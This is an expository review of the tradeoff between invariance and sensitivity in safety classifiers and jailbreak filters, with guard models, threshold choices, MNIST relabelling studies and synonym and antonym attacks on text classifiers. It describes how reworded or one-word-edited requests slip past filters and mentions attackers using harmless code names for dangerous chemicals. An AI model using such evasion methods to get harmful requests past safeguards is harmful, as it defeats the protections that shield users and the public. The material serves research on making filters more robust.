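# The tradeoff between invariance and sensitivity in safety classifiers and jailbreak filters

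## What safety classifiers must ignore and what they must notice

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. The text may be a question to an AI system, the system's answer, or an action that an AI agent is about to take. A classifier that blocks what it labels harmful is also called a filter. Companies place classifiers around their main model because training does not reliably keep that model from helping with weapons or fraud. Some users also write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a harmful request past the safeguards.

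A safety classifier should give the same verdict when only the wording, language or formatting of a request changes, a property called invariance. It also needs sensitivity, which means changing its verdict when a small edit changes what the person is asking for. A perfect classifier would have both properties, but real classifiers learn from a limited set of examples, and training that strengthens one property can weaken the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proved that this conflict exists for a common way of training image classifiers.

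### Where the classifier sits

The simplest place for a classifier is in front of the main model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a freely downloadable classifier, describes this arrangement. The classifier receives the prompt first and returns a verdict, a policy category and a confidence. The application then decides whether to let the prompt through, block it, send it to a larger model or pass it to a human reviewer. Blocking at this stage wastes little computation because the main model has not yet written anything, but the classifier can judge only the request.

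A classifier can also check the main model's answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a separate task from checking the user's prompt, and gives a single model different instructions for each. In its example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the system gives a harmful answer by suggesting they steal one from a zoo. Many output classifiers wait for the complete answer. Others, such as *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), score it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and can stop it midway, though the user may already have seen the earlier part.

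The third option is to classify the whole exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used an "exchange classifier", which first scores the prompt alone, then scores the prompt and answer together as the answer grows. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary by their employer, Anthropic, they did this because attackers had got models to discuss dangerous chemicals under harmless code names, and such answers look innocent without the prompt.

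The correct verdict also depends on the classifier's position. An input's true label is the verdict that competent human judges would give when applying the policy, and judges of a prompt can properly disagree with judges of its answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had seven language models answer about 6,000 prompts. The prompt's label matched the answer's label in only 50.46% of 41,944 pairs, mostly because the models gave safe answers to prompts marked malicious. Two of the four prompt collections used "malicious" for attempts to override a system's instructions, which is different from asking for something harmful, so the result does not mean that prompt filters are wrong half the time.

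Most of the classifiers in the following chapters are guard models, which are safety classifiers built from a language model. The main families are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, NVIDIA's NemoGuard, WildGuard, PolyGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. HaloGuard and Shieldstral followed in 2026.

### From text to score to verdict

A typical guard model answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe". Before it produces that word, it computes a raw number for each candidate, and those numbers hold more information than the word does. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, write out the usual conversion. If *u* is the raw number for "unsafe" and *s* the one for "safe", then

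p(unsafe) = exp(*u*) / (exp(*u*) + exp(*s*)).

When the two numbers are equal the score is 0.5. When *u* is larger by 1, it is about 0.73.

The classifier flags every input that scores at or above the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is a natural default, but operators can choose another. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla prompts that refuses a prompt at an unsafe score of 0.43, sends uncertain cases to review and allows the rest. The guard also has a setting of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more. Cunningham and colleagues based their thresholds on the burden to users, choosing values at which their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The first threshold can be much lower where a flag only sends the exchange to a second, better classifier, because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but doesn't bother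 the user.

### One question and two edits

Take the question "How do I get into my own locked car?" A filter should pass it. Now edit it in two ways.

The first edit changes almost every word but keeps the same request: "I've shut my keys inside my vehicle. What are the options for opening the door?" The second edit only replaces "own" with "neighbour's", but the person now seems to want help breaking into somebody else's car. The neighbour might have asked for the favour, so a policy has to say how to judge such cases. This example assumes the policy counts the question as harmful. The filter must then give the same verdict after the first edit and a different one after the second, even though the first changes far more words.

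In a sensitivity-based attack, an edit changes the classifier's verdict but not the true label. For example, someone whose question about getting into a neighbour's car was blocked rewords it until the filter passes it. In an invariance-based attack, a small edit changes the true label but not the verdict. For example, the attacker takes a question about getting into their own car, which the filter passes, and swaps one word to make it about the neighbour's car, and the filter still passes it.

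Tramèr and colleagues state both definitions formally. Let *f* be the classifier, *O* the "oracle" that supplies true labels, *x* an input that *f* labels correctly, and *x\** an edited version within some fixed distance of *x*. A sensitivity-based attack succeeds when *f(x\*) ≠ f(x)*, on the assumption that an edit so small leaves the true label unchanged. An invariance-based attack succeeds when *f(x\*) = f(x)* although *O(x\*) ≠ O(x)*. They worked with images, where distance can be measured in pixels. Text has no equally obvious measure, and the locked car example shows why counting words is a poor one. A definition for text therefore has to replace the size limit on rewordings with a requirement that they preserve meaning.

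These failures can occur without an attacker. A driver standing in a car park may happen to use the one phrasing that triggers the filter. With honest users and attackers both counted, a filter can fail in four ways.

| | Missed harm (false negative) | False alarm (false positive) |
|---|---|---|
| **Excess sensitivity:** the meaning stays, the verdict changes | The filter flags the question about the neighbour's car but passes a rewording of it | The filter passes the question about one's own car but flags a rewording of it |
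| **Excess invariance:** the meaning changes, the verdict stays | The filter passes the question about one's own car, and still passes it after the swap to "neighbour's" | The filter flags the question about the neighbour's car, and still flags it after the swap to "own" |

In the sense used here, an excessively sensitive filter can miss harm, and an excessively invariant one can raise false alarms. This differs from everyday speech, where an over-sensitive filter is one that blocks too much, and from medical statistics, where "sensitivity" is the share of true cases that a test catches. The false alarm in the bottom row, where a filter reacts to an alarming word whatever the sentence means, is probably the one most users have met. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives a question about how to "kill" a computer process as an example of what benchmarks of harmless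 prompts test.

### Moving the threshold and changing the shape

Anyone who runs a classifier already faces one tradeoff. Lowering the threshold reduces or leaves unchanged the false negative rate (the share of harmful inputs that pass), but raises or leaves unchanged the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged). Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier with a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The two modes behave like two thresholds on one model. The Qwen Team compared them by F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful inputs caught. The largest version scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat benchmark, but 91.4 in strict mode and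 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis benchmark. For the same model, the better mode depended on how strict each benchmark's own labels were.

The tradeoff between invariance and sensitivity concerns something else, namely how the scores rise and fall around each input. Call this the classifier's shape. Suppose a guard gives these scores, with higher meaning more harmful:

- 0.20 for the question about one's own car
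- 0.60 for a rewording of it
- 0.50 for the question about the neighbour's car
- 0.85 for a rewording of that

No threshold classifies all four questions correctly, because one of the harmless questions scores higher than one of the harmful ones. At a threshold of 0.45, the guard flags a harmless question, and at 0.70 it lets a harmful one through. The operator can choose which error to accept, but avoiding both requires retraining the guard to score the questions differently.

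The choice of threshold also affects invariance. Two versions of a text get different verdicts exactly when the threshold falls between their scores, so moving it can remove a particular disagreement. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports two polite refusals with the same meaning that scored 0.98 and 0.41 on a scale where high means safe, so a threshold of 0.5 classified the second as unsafe. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would pass both, but it would also pass every harmful answer that scores between 0.40 and 0.50.

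Ding and colleagues tested how much threshold tuning can help existing guards. They relabelled one benchmark under strict, moderate and loose policies and chose a new threshold for each. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts still fell by 19.2% from its best policy to its worst. Part of that drop comes from the change in how many examples count as harmful, which is half the benchmark under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. F1 tends to fall when harmful examples become rarer, even if the guard's error rates stay the same. The rest of the drop is hard to attribute to the threshold, since they had already tuned it for each policy.

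In other cases the threshold does seem to be at fault. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that, of several guards, Qwen3Guard has the best average on a measure of how well scores rank harmful inputs above harmless ones across all thresholds, but at a fixed threshold it trails LLaDA-Guard on two sets of prompts. A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the threshold is at fault.

### A filter that flags by topic

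Suppose somebody tests a filter on 100 harmful prompts, each matched with a harmless one that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, like the two questions about the car. The filter works by topic alone. If "breaking into cars" is on its list, it flags every prompt on that subject, and if not, it passes them all.

Rewording any of the 200 prompts doesn't change its topic, so the filter's verdict doesn't change either. The flip rate, defined here as the share of prompts whose verdict changes after a rewording, is therefore 0%, the best possible score.

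If *k* of the 100 topics are on the list, the filter flags both members of *k* pairs, which gives *k* correct flags and *k* false alarms. It passes both members of the other 100 − *k* pairs, which gives 100 − *k* correct passes and as many missed harms. It therefore gets *k* + (100 − *k*) = 100 of the 200 verdicts right, an accuracy of 50% whatever *k* is. It never gets both verdicts in a pair right, because it gives both members the same verdict. A coin toss would also score about 50% on single prompts, but it would get both verdicts right in about a quarter of the pairs, so the filter does worse than chance on pairs.

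Lengthening or shortening this filter's list is equivalent to moving a threshold. The false positive rate is *k*% and the false negative rate is (100 − *k*)%, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. No change to the list's length lets the filter separate any of the pairs.

Real guards can come close to this. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs of answers, each with one harmful and one harmless answer to the same prompt. The guard judged both answers correctly in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the harmless one. Its accuracy on single answers was therefore about 57%, slightly better than chance, but random guessing would get both answers right in 25% of pairs. They concluded that the guard had learned to judge the prompt, which the two answers share.

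In one attempted repair, they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones. The false positive rate halved, but the share of harmful answers caught fell by 17 percentage points. By their account, the guard had started to treat whole topics as safe, which means that *k* in the calculation above had gone down.

Consistency has to be judged alongside accuracy, and training for consistency alone can reduce accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer the average score of its group. The models' verdicts then flipped between paraphrases much less often, but accuracy also fell because the scores had drifted towards "safe". The researchers called the result robust "in a trivial sense".

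A test that contains only harmful prompts has a similar flaw, since a system that refuses everything passes it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) shows this in chat models' own refusals of encoded prompts. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful requests at rates only 0.08 apart. Adding harmless requests in the same encoding showed that one model refused harmful and harmless requests equally often, while the other refused harmful requests at a rate 0.61 higher than harmless ones.

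## Handwritten digits and the formal tradeoff

A filter that judges prompts only by topic gives the same verdict when somebody rewords a prompt, but also when somebody turns a harmless prompt into a harmful one on the same subject. Research on this excess invariance began with images. Most earlier studies of attacks on image classifiers had looked at excess sensitivity, where adding noise too faint for people to see changes the classifier's answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) argued that classifiers also ignore changes that people find obvious.

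To show this, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a long list of numbers and classifies it using only the first few (ten for handwritten digits, 1,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs). They combined those first numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They found the same weakness in ResNet-152, a standard network that can't run backwards, by searching for images with nearly identical scores.

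They blamed cross-entropy, the usual training objective. It trains a network to predict the labels of its training images, and once a few features are enough for that, using others barely improves the objective. Their remedy adds a second classifier trained to recover the label from the ignored numbers, while the main network is trained to remove information about the label from those numbers.

These attacks could change an image without limit, which Tramèr and colleagues later thought too generous to the attacker. If a classifier misreads one particular 3 as an 8, an attacker could replace any correctly classified 8 with that 3 and claim success. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked at small edits instead, and argued that defending a classifier against noise can make it too invariant. Their simplest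 example is a classifier that gives every input the same answer, so neither noise nor anything else can change its output. A more realistic one rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Rounding removes most noise, but it can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4.

### How a safe radius goes wrong

Tramèr and colleagues turned such examples into a general argument. Their definitions of the two attacks, given in the previous chapter, limit the size of the edit to ε. For an invariance-based attack, the oracle *O* must also assign the edited input a real label. It assigns ⊥, meaning "none", to an image that people can't read, so smudging a digit beyond recognition doesn't count.

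The usual defence against sensitivity-based attacks is adversarial training. For each training image, it searches for the most damaging edit within a radius ε of the original, then trains the classifier to give the edited image the original label. This assumes that no edit within ε changes the true label.

Whether that is safe depends on the smallest edit that changes the true label. They write ‖Δ‖ for the size of an edit Δ. For an input *x* with label *y*, the size of the smallest such edit is

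ε\*(*x*) = min { ‖Δ‖ : *O*(*x* + Δ) ∉ {*y*, ⊥} }.

They also need to define when a distance measure suits the task. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every input, all inputs with the same true label are closer to it than any input with a different label, and misaligned otherwise. Pixel distances are misaligned. The researchers replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then made a second version by adding random noise with exactly the same straight-line distance, which people barely notice.

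Suppose alignment fails at an input *x*. Let *x₂* be the nearest input with a different label, which by definition lies at distance ε\*(*x*). Because the distance is misaligned, some input *x₁* has the same label as *x* but is farther from *x* than *x₂* is. Somebody training a classifier has to pick a radius.

With a radius below ε\*(*x*), the training requirement at *x* doesn't extend as far as *x₁*. The classifier may then change its answer there, although nothing relevant has changed. With a radius above ε\*(*x*), the requirement covers *x₂*, so a classifier that meets it gives *x₂* the label *y*, which is wrong. Only this error is certain. A classifier with a small radius might still get *x₁* right, for instance because it has seen similar examples. (The paper groups a radius of exactly ε\*(*x*) with the small ones, but under its own definitions an edit of that size already falls inside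 the radius.)

### Counting words in the locked-car question

The same argument works for text, given a way to measure the distance between two texts. A simple measure is the fewest word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. For example, suppose *x* is "How do I get into my own locked car?", which the filter should pass. Replacing "own" with "neighbour's" is one edit and changes the true label, so ε\*(*x*) = 1.

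The harmless rewording was "I've shut my keys inside my vehicle. What are the options for opening the door?" It has 15 words, and only one "my" can stay in place from the original, so it is 14 edits away. The harmful question is only 1 edit away, so the distance is badly misaligned.

A radius of 0 gives no protection against rewording. At a radius of 1, the filter must already pass the question about the neighbour's car. The radius has to be 14 to cover the rewording. The original question has nine words, so replacing all nine and adding up to five more can turn it into any text of up to 14 words. A filter that kept its verdict within that radius would have to pass every request of 14 words or fewer, including harmful ones.

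The same conflict arises in trained text classifiers as in simple word counts, and the next chapter describes it using synonyms and antonyms. The obvious solution is a distance based on meaning, which would put the rewording close to the original and the sentence about the neighbour's car far away.

### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

Tramèr and colleagues proved in their Lemma 4 that constructing a distance aligned with the oracle is as hard as the original problem of constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

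The proof goes in both directions. Someone with an aligned distance for judging prompts can build a perfect filter from one harmful and one harmless reference prompt. The filter gives each new prompt the label of the nearer reference. Alignment guarantees that this label is correct, because a harmful prompt is closer to every harmful prompt than to any harmless one, and the same holds for harmless prompts with the labels swapped. With more than two classes, the method needs one example of each.

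Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. They wouldn't need this distance, though, because the classifier already labels every input correctly.

The lemma covers only perfect alignment. A tool that recognises most paraphrases can still help train a filter, even if it sometimes treats a change of meaning as a change of wording. But the filter may learn those errors, so somebody has to check for them against human judgement.

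### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had managed to train strongly robust classifiers. They measured edits by ℓ0 distance, which is the number of pixels changed out of 784, and by ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

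To turn an 8 into another digit by changing few pixels, their program took the training images of other digits and made many variants of each by slightly rotating, shifting, stretching and resizing it. It picked the variant closest to the 8 and grouped the pixels that differed into clusters. It then tried changing different combinations of clusters and used a generative model to choose the result that looked most like a real digit. The successful edits changed about 26 pixels on average. For the ℓ∞ distance, the program blended the original towards a digit of another class, with no pixel changing by more than ε. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit.

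Forty people then labelled the edited digits, mixed with untouched ones. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a label and that label differed from the original. The ℓ0 edits succeeded for 55% of digits. At ε = 0.3, the ℓ∞ edits succeeded for 21% when the program made them and 26% when the researcher did. At ε = 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The large gap at 0.4 suggests that the automated search missed many label-changing edits within the limit.

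The researchers then ran existing classifiers on the digits that people now read differently. The table compares the classifiers' agreement with people on these digits to their accuracy under the usual noise attacks, where the original label counts as correct.

| Classifier | Noise attack, ε = 0.3 | Relabelled digits, ε = 0.3 | Noise attack, ε = 0.4 | Relabelled digits, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
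| No defence | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarial training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

At ε = 0.3, the two classifiers that resisted noise best never agreed with people on digits that people relabelled after an edit. The percentages are based on few images, since only a minority of the automated edits changed the label people gave, but agreement was much lower than for the undefended classifier at both edit sizes.

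One classifier came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no edit up to ε = 0.4 could change its correct answer. It agreed with people on 60% of the automated edits of that size according to the paper's introduction, or 63% according to its results section. It agreed with them on 12% of the handmade edits, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. A classifier that ignored the edits altogether would score nearly the same, since people had switched labels on 37% of the automated digits and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for edited digits that people now read differently.

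The researchers also trained a series of classifiers with radii from 0 to 0.4. As the radius grew, the classifiers resisted noise better and agreed with people less on the relabelled digits. Even a classifier trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse on these digits than an undefended one. The formal argument doesn't account for this result, because it predicts a forced error only when the radius is large enough to include the relabelled digit. In practice, excess invariance extended beyond the training radius. A classifier trained at 0.2 had almost no resistance to noise at 0.3, yet it did worse than the undefended one on relabelled digits at 0.3 and above.

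An obvious response is to train on both kinds of example. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues did this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They generated 500 label-changing digits with the earlier program and had ten people label them. They tested on 100 noisy digits and the 100 handmade ones from the earlier work.

| Training | Correct on noisy digits | Correct on relabelled digits |
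|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 80% |
| Noise only | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Noise, then relabelled digits | 52.1% | 67% |
| Both at once | 79% | 71% |

Training on both at once gave the best balance. Compared with noise training alone, it gained 13 points on relabelled digits and lost 10 on noisy ones, so it mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues gave the standard classifier the program's own labels instead, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

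### Features that survive too much

A classifier can ignore a visible change from a 3 to a 5 and still score well on a normal test. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to what they call overly robust features, which predict the label well within a dataset but barely change even under edits that change what people see. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and it remains one under noise of size 0.4. It is presumably a poor clue in handwriting generally.

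The tradeoff can be worked out exactly in an artificial two-class task. One feature, *x₁*, is +1/2 for one class and −1/2 for the other, and it alone determines the true label. Another feature, *x₂*, is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in the wider world. But people who assemble datasets leave out odd cases, so in the resulting data *x₂* matches the label, say, 95% of the time.

A classifier that looks only at *x₂* is then about 95% accurate. No edit smaller than 1 can flip the sign of *x₂*, so the classifier keeps that accuracy under noise of size 0.99. But an edit slightly larger than 1/2 flips *x₁* and with it the true label. An attacker can therefore change the true label of any input without changing the classifier's answer.

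The task also has many other features, each of which weakly predicts the label. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the tidied data uses these too, and an attacker can flip its answer by changing all of them slightly. Training on the same dataset can therefore produce either failure. In a safety classifier's training data, the topic of a prompt could act as *x₂*. If nearly every training prompt about break-ins is harmful, the topic predicts the label, and rewording a prompt doesn't change its topic.

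This account suggests a remedy called data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. If the trainers know that *x₂* is irrelevant, they can randomize it in the copies so that only *x₁* still predicts the label. The researchers tried a version of this on MNIST by rotating and shifting digits before adding noise. The resulting classifiers agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits, but those trained against large noise still did worse than an undefended classifier. Augmentation also requires the trainers to know beforehand which changes are irrelevant, and by Lemma 4 there is no easy way to know this in every case.

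Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, concluded that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. They measured how far apart the classes lie in common image datasets. Every MNIST test digit is at least 0.812 in ℓ∞ distance from any training digit with a different label. The regions within 0.4 of two such digits don't overlap, so a classifier can keep its answer constant inside each region without contradicting either label. They proved that when classes are separated like this, some classifier makes no errors on the data and resists all noise up to half the gap.

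The two results are compatible. Yang and colleagues measure accuracy on digits like those in the dataset, while the relabelled digits lie in the gaps between them, where MNIST has no examples but people can still judge which digit an image shows. Users can type anything into a filter, so its accuracy in such gaps matters a good deal.

### How far the result reaches

The argument shows that a classifier faces a tradeoff when it must obey a badly chosen notion of similarity everywhere. The tradeoff does not apply to every classifier, because the proof allows for one that always agrees with the oracle and so suffers neither kind of attack. But such a classifier cannot be obtained just by requiring constant answers within a fixed radius of a misaligned distance.

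One could therefore let the radius vary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, proved that for some data, a fixed radius only slightly too large makes the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of all inputs. They propose giving each training example its own radius, such as half the distance to the nearest example with a different label. This keeps the circles around differently labelled examples from overlapping, but it doesn't fix the distance measure itself. In the car example, the question about one's own car would get a radius of half a word, so the filter would gain no protection against rewording. And if the training data lacked the question about the neighbour's car, the radius could still be far too large.

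In theory, training for robustness within a small radius ε shifts a classifier's boundary only slightly. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compared the best possible robust classifier with the best possible ordinary one, with no restriction on the complexity of either. They proved that the boundary between the two classes moves by at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the original boundary is smooth. The result assumes that, near the boundary, the difference between how common the two classes are grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. Their version for finite data also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For images the size of MNIST digits with ε at 0.1, that number has over a thousand digits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee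 that any real training run will keep the shift this small.

Whether the radii in common use are small enough depends on how people see the perturbed images. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same tradeoff in photographs once researchers could train robust classifiers for them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) later trained one for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified 73.71% of 10,000 test images under attacks that change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, the standard limit. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified.

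They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted the picture. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the labellers chose the same new label as the classifier. That is roughly 280 images, or just under 3% of the test set, in which the attack seems to have produced a different digit. The standard test counts each as a failure of the classifier, and so gives a better score to a classifier that keeps the original label. The panel was very small, with only three labellers, all from the same team. The team also assumed that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, although these would include any image whose digit had changed while the classifier's label stayed the same.

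Larger experiments on people support the finding that such edits exist. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed online participants photographs of animals with small edits and asked them to sort the images into nine categories. Edits designed with an ordinary network hardly changed people's answers. But when the researchers used an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal at the largest edit size they considered small. They could also steer people towards a chosen category 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, but longer viewing made little difference. Adversarial training apparently makes a network rely on features closer to those people use, so an attack on it is more likely to change what people see. Fort (2025), in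 *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a lecture audience that read an attacked image of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain, as his classifier had. That evidence is limited to two images and a short list of possible answers.

Not every change that a classifier ignores is an invariance-based attack in the sense used here. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible edits to CIFAR-10 images that were designed to leave a classifier's answers unchanged. The classifier kept all its original answers with near-total confidence, while a separately trained one recognised only 48.5% of the edited images. Adversarial training didn't help. But the edited images became coloured noise rather than pictures of something else. None of the ten labels the classifier must choose from is correct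 for such an image, so the oracle would answer ⊥ and the definition would exclude it.

When only some edits within a radius change the label, training can treat them differently from the rest. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) does this on CIFAR-10 at twice the standard limit. Ordinary adversarial training at that size had cut one common method's accuracy on unedited images from 81% to 65%, partly because it trained the classifier to label pictures "frog" even when they had begun to look like deer. The paper's method alternates between training the classifier to keep its answer for edits that a model of visual similarity rates as minor, and letting the answer move part of the way towards the new class for strong edits that are likely to alter the object. Its classifiers resisted noise better than earlier ones at both the standard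 and doubled limits. But the edited images have no human labels, so the method uses the classifier's own predictions instead and depends on them already roughly matching what people see.

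## Synonyms and antonyms in text classifiers

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) used lists of synonyms and antonyms, rather than a count of changed words, to tell which edits change a text's meaning. Their sensitivity-based attack replaces words with synonyms, which should leave the true label unchanged. If the classifier's answer changes anyway, they call the result a fickle example. Their invariance-based attack replaces a single word with its antonym, which should change the true label. If the classifier's answer stays the same, they call the result an obstinate example.

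The main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one pair, the premise is "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts," and the hypothesis is "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, and that's all that matters." BERT, a small language model that researchers often train as a classifier, correctly answered "entailment" with 99.3% confidence.

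To make a fickle example, the program changed "employers" to "employer" in the premise and "continued" to "incessant" in the hypothesis, and BERT's prediction switched to "neutral". To make an obstinate example, it changed "Employers" in the hypothesis to "employee". BERT still predicted "entailment" with 99.5% confidence, even though the premise is about employers and doesn't show that their employees are driving.

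### When the word lists are wrong

The fickle example shows a weakness of the method, since "have incessant to operate" isn't English. A synonym can also fit one sentence but not another. Chen and colleagues give the phrase "the whole race of human kind", where replacing "race" with its synonym "competition" changes the meaning.

Replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the correct label. Suppose the premise is that the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun", and the hypothesis is that we should have some outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" leaves the entailment in place because the second half of the premise still supports it. The attack program makes this problem worse because it searches for swaps that leave the classifier's answer unchanged, so it will tend to find antonyms that should not change the answer. The researchers reduced the risk by choosing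 tasks where one opposite word usually breaks the relation between two sentences, and by leaving out pairs labelled neutral.

How often people judge that a synonym swap changes the meaning depends on what they are asked. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate individual swaps from four attack programs. TextFooler's swaps were rated best, but only 24% of those shown in context scored above 5 out of 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree" that the meaning survives. An attack usually swaps several words, and they counted it as valid only if every swap was. If swaps are independent and each has a 24% chance of being valid, three swaps would all be valid about 1.4% of the time. Under the same assumption, and taking into account how many words each attack changed, they estimated that between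 96% and 99% of successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its label. A film review that goes from "superb" to "pleasant" is still positive. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a test that comes closer to checking the true label, in which annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. Their answer stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and for 71% of the texts that the researchers had altered to make the attack succeed. Some of the changed answers may be noise, because the annotators spent only about ten seconds on each one.

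Some word substitutions clearly change the correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that the TextFooler attack had changed a film's description from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although many readers would also consider the new description negative. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on similarity and grammar, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Training a classifier on the original TextFooler examples lowered its accuracy, but training it on examples that met the stricter limits did not.

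TextFooler accepts a replacement if its similarity to the original word is at least 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical. Chen and colleagues required 0.8, which is below the 0.9 that Morris and colleagues had recommended, but their synonyms are probably still better than those Hauser and colleagues criticised. Chen and colleagues base their claim that synonym edits usually preserve the label on evaluations by the creators of TextFooler and a similar program. Hauser and colleagues dispute the conclusions of those evaluations.

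### Training against synonym swaps

Chen and colleagues used *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) to make a classifier resist synonyms. During training, SAFER randomly replaces words in each example with related words and keeps the original label. To classify a new text, the full method labels many randomly altered copies and returns the most common label.

This vote makes it possible to prove that synonym swaps can't change the answer. Synonyms have similar lists of possible replacements. Suppose an attacker can replace two words in a text, and each word's list overlaps with those of its synonyms by at least 90%. The random copies of the original text and those of any attacked version then overlap by at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so an answer's share of the vote can differ by at most 19 percentage points between the two. In the worst case, the leading answer loses 19 points and the runner-up gains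 19, so a lead of more than 38 points guarantees that the answer stays the same.

On IMDb, a collection of film reviews, an attack cut ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. With SAFER, BERT classified 87.35% of reviews correctly with a guarantee that no combination of listed synonyms could change the answer. Like the guarantees for handwritten digits, this one covers every edit within its limits, including any that people would say changes the meaning. Ye and colleagues built the lists by following chains of synonyms, so a replacement can be a synonym of a synonym, and they found that accuracy eventually fell as the lists grew. A simpler network classified 88.1% of unedited reviews correctly with up to 100 words in a list, but only 67.5% with up to 1,000.

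Chen and colleagues used SAFER to train BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, and attacked both after every pass through the data. They counted an attack on a sentence pair as successful if the program found at least one edit that worked. On BERT, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from about 37% to 11%, while the antonym success rate rose from about 57% to 63%. On RoBERTa, synonym success fell from 31% to 10% and antonym success rose from 56% to 67%.

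They attribute the rise to distance–oracle misalignment, the mismatch between measured distance and true labels described in the previous chapter. In *Balancing Tradeoffs between Fickleness and Obstinacy in NLP Models*, a short summary of the work, Chen adds that they expected the effect in text partly because automatic synonym swaps sometimes change the true label. But the formal argument guarantees an error only if the label-changing edit lies within the range that training covers, and Ye and colleagues had processed their word lists to keep antonyms far apart. The classifiers may have learned a broader rule, that changes to single words seldom matter. Smaller training batches strengthened both effects, which Chen and colleagues read as a sign that the models were overfitting to the synonym swaps.

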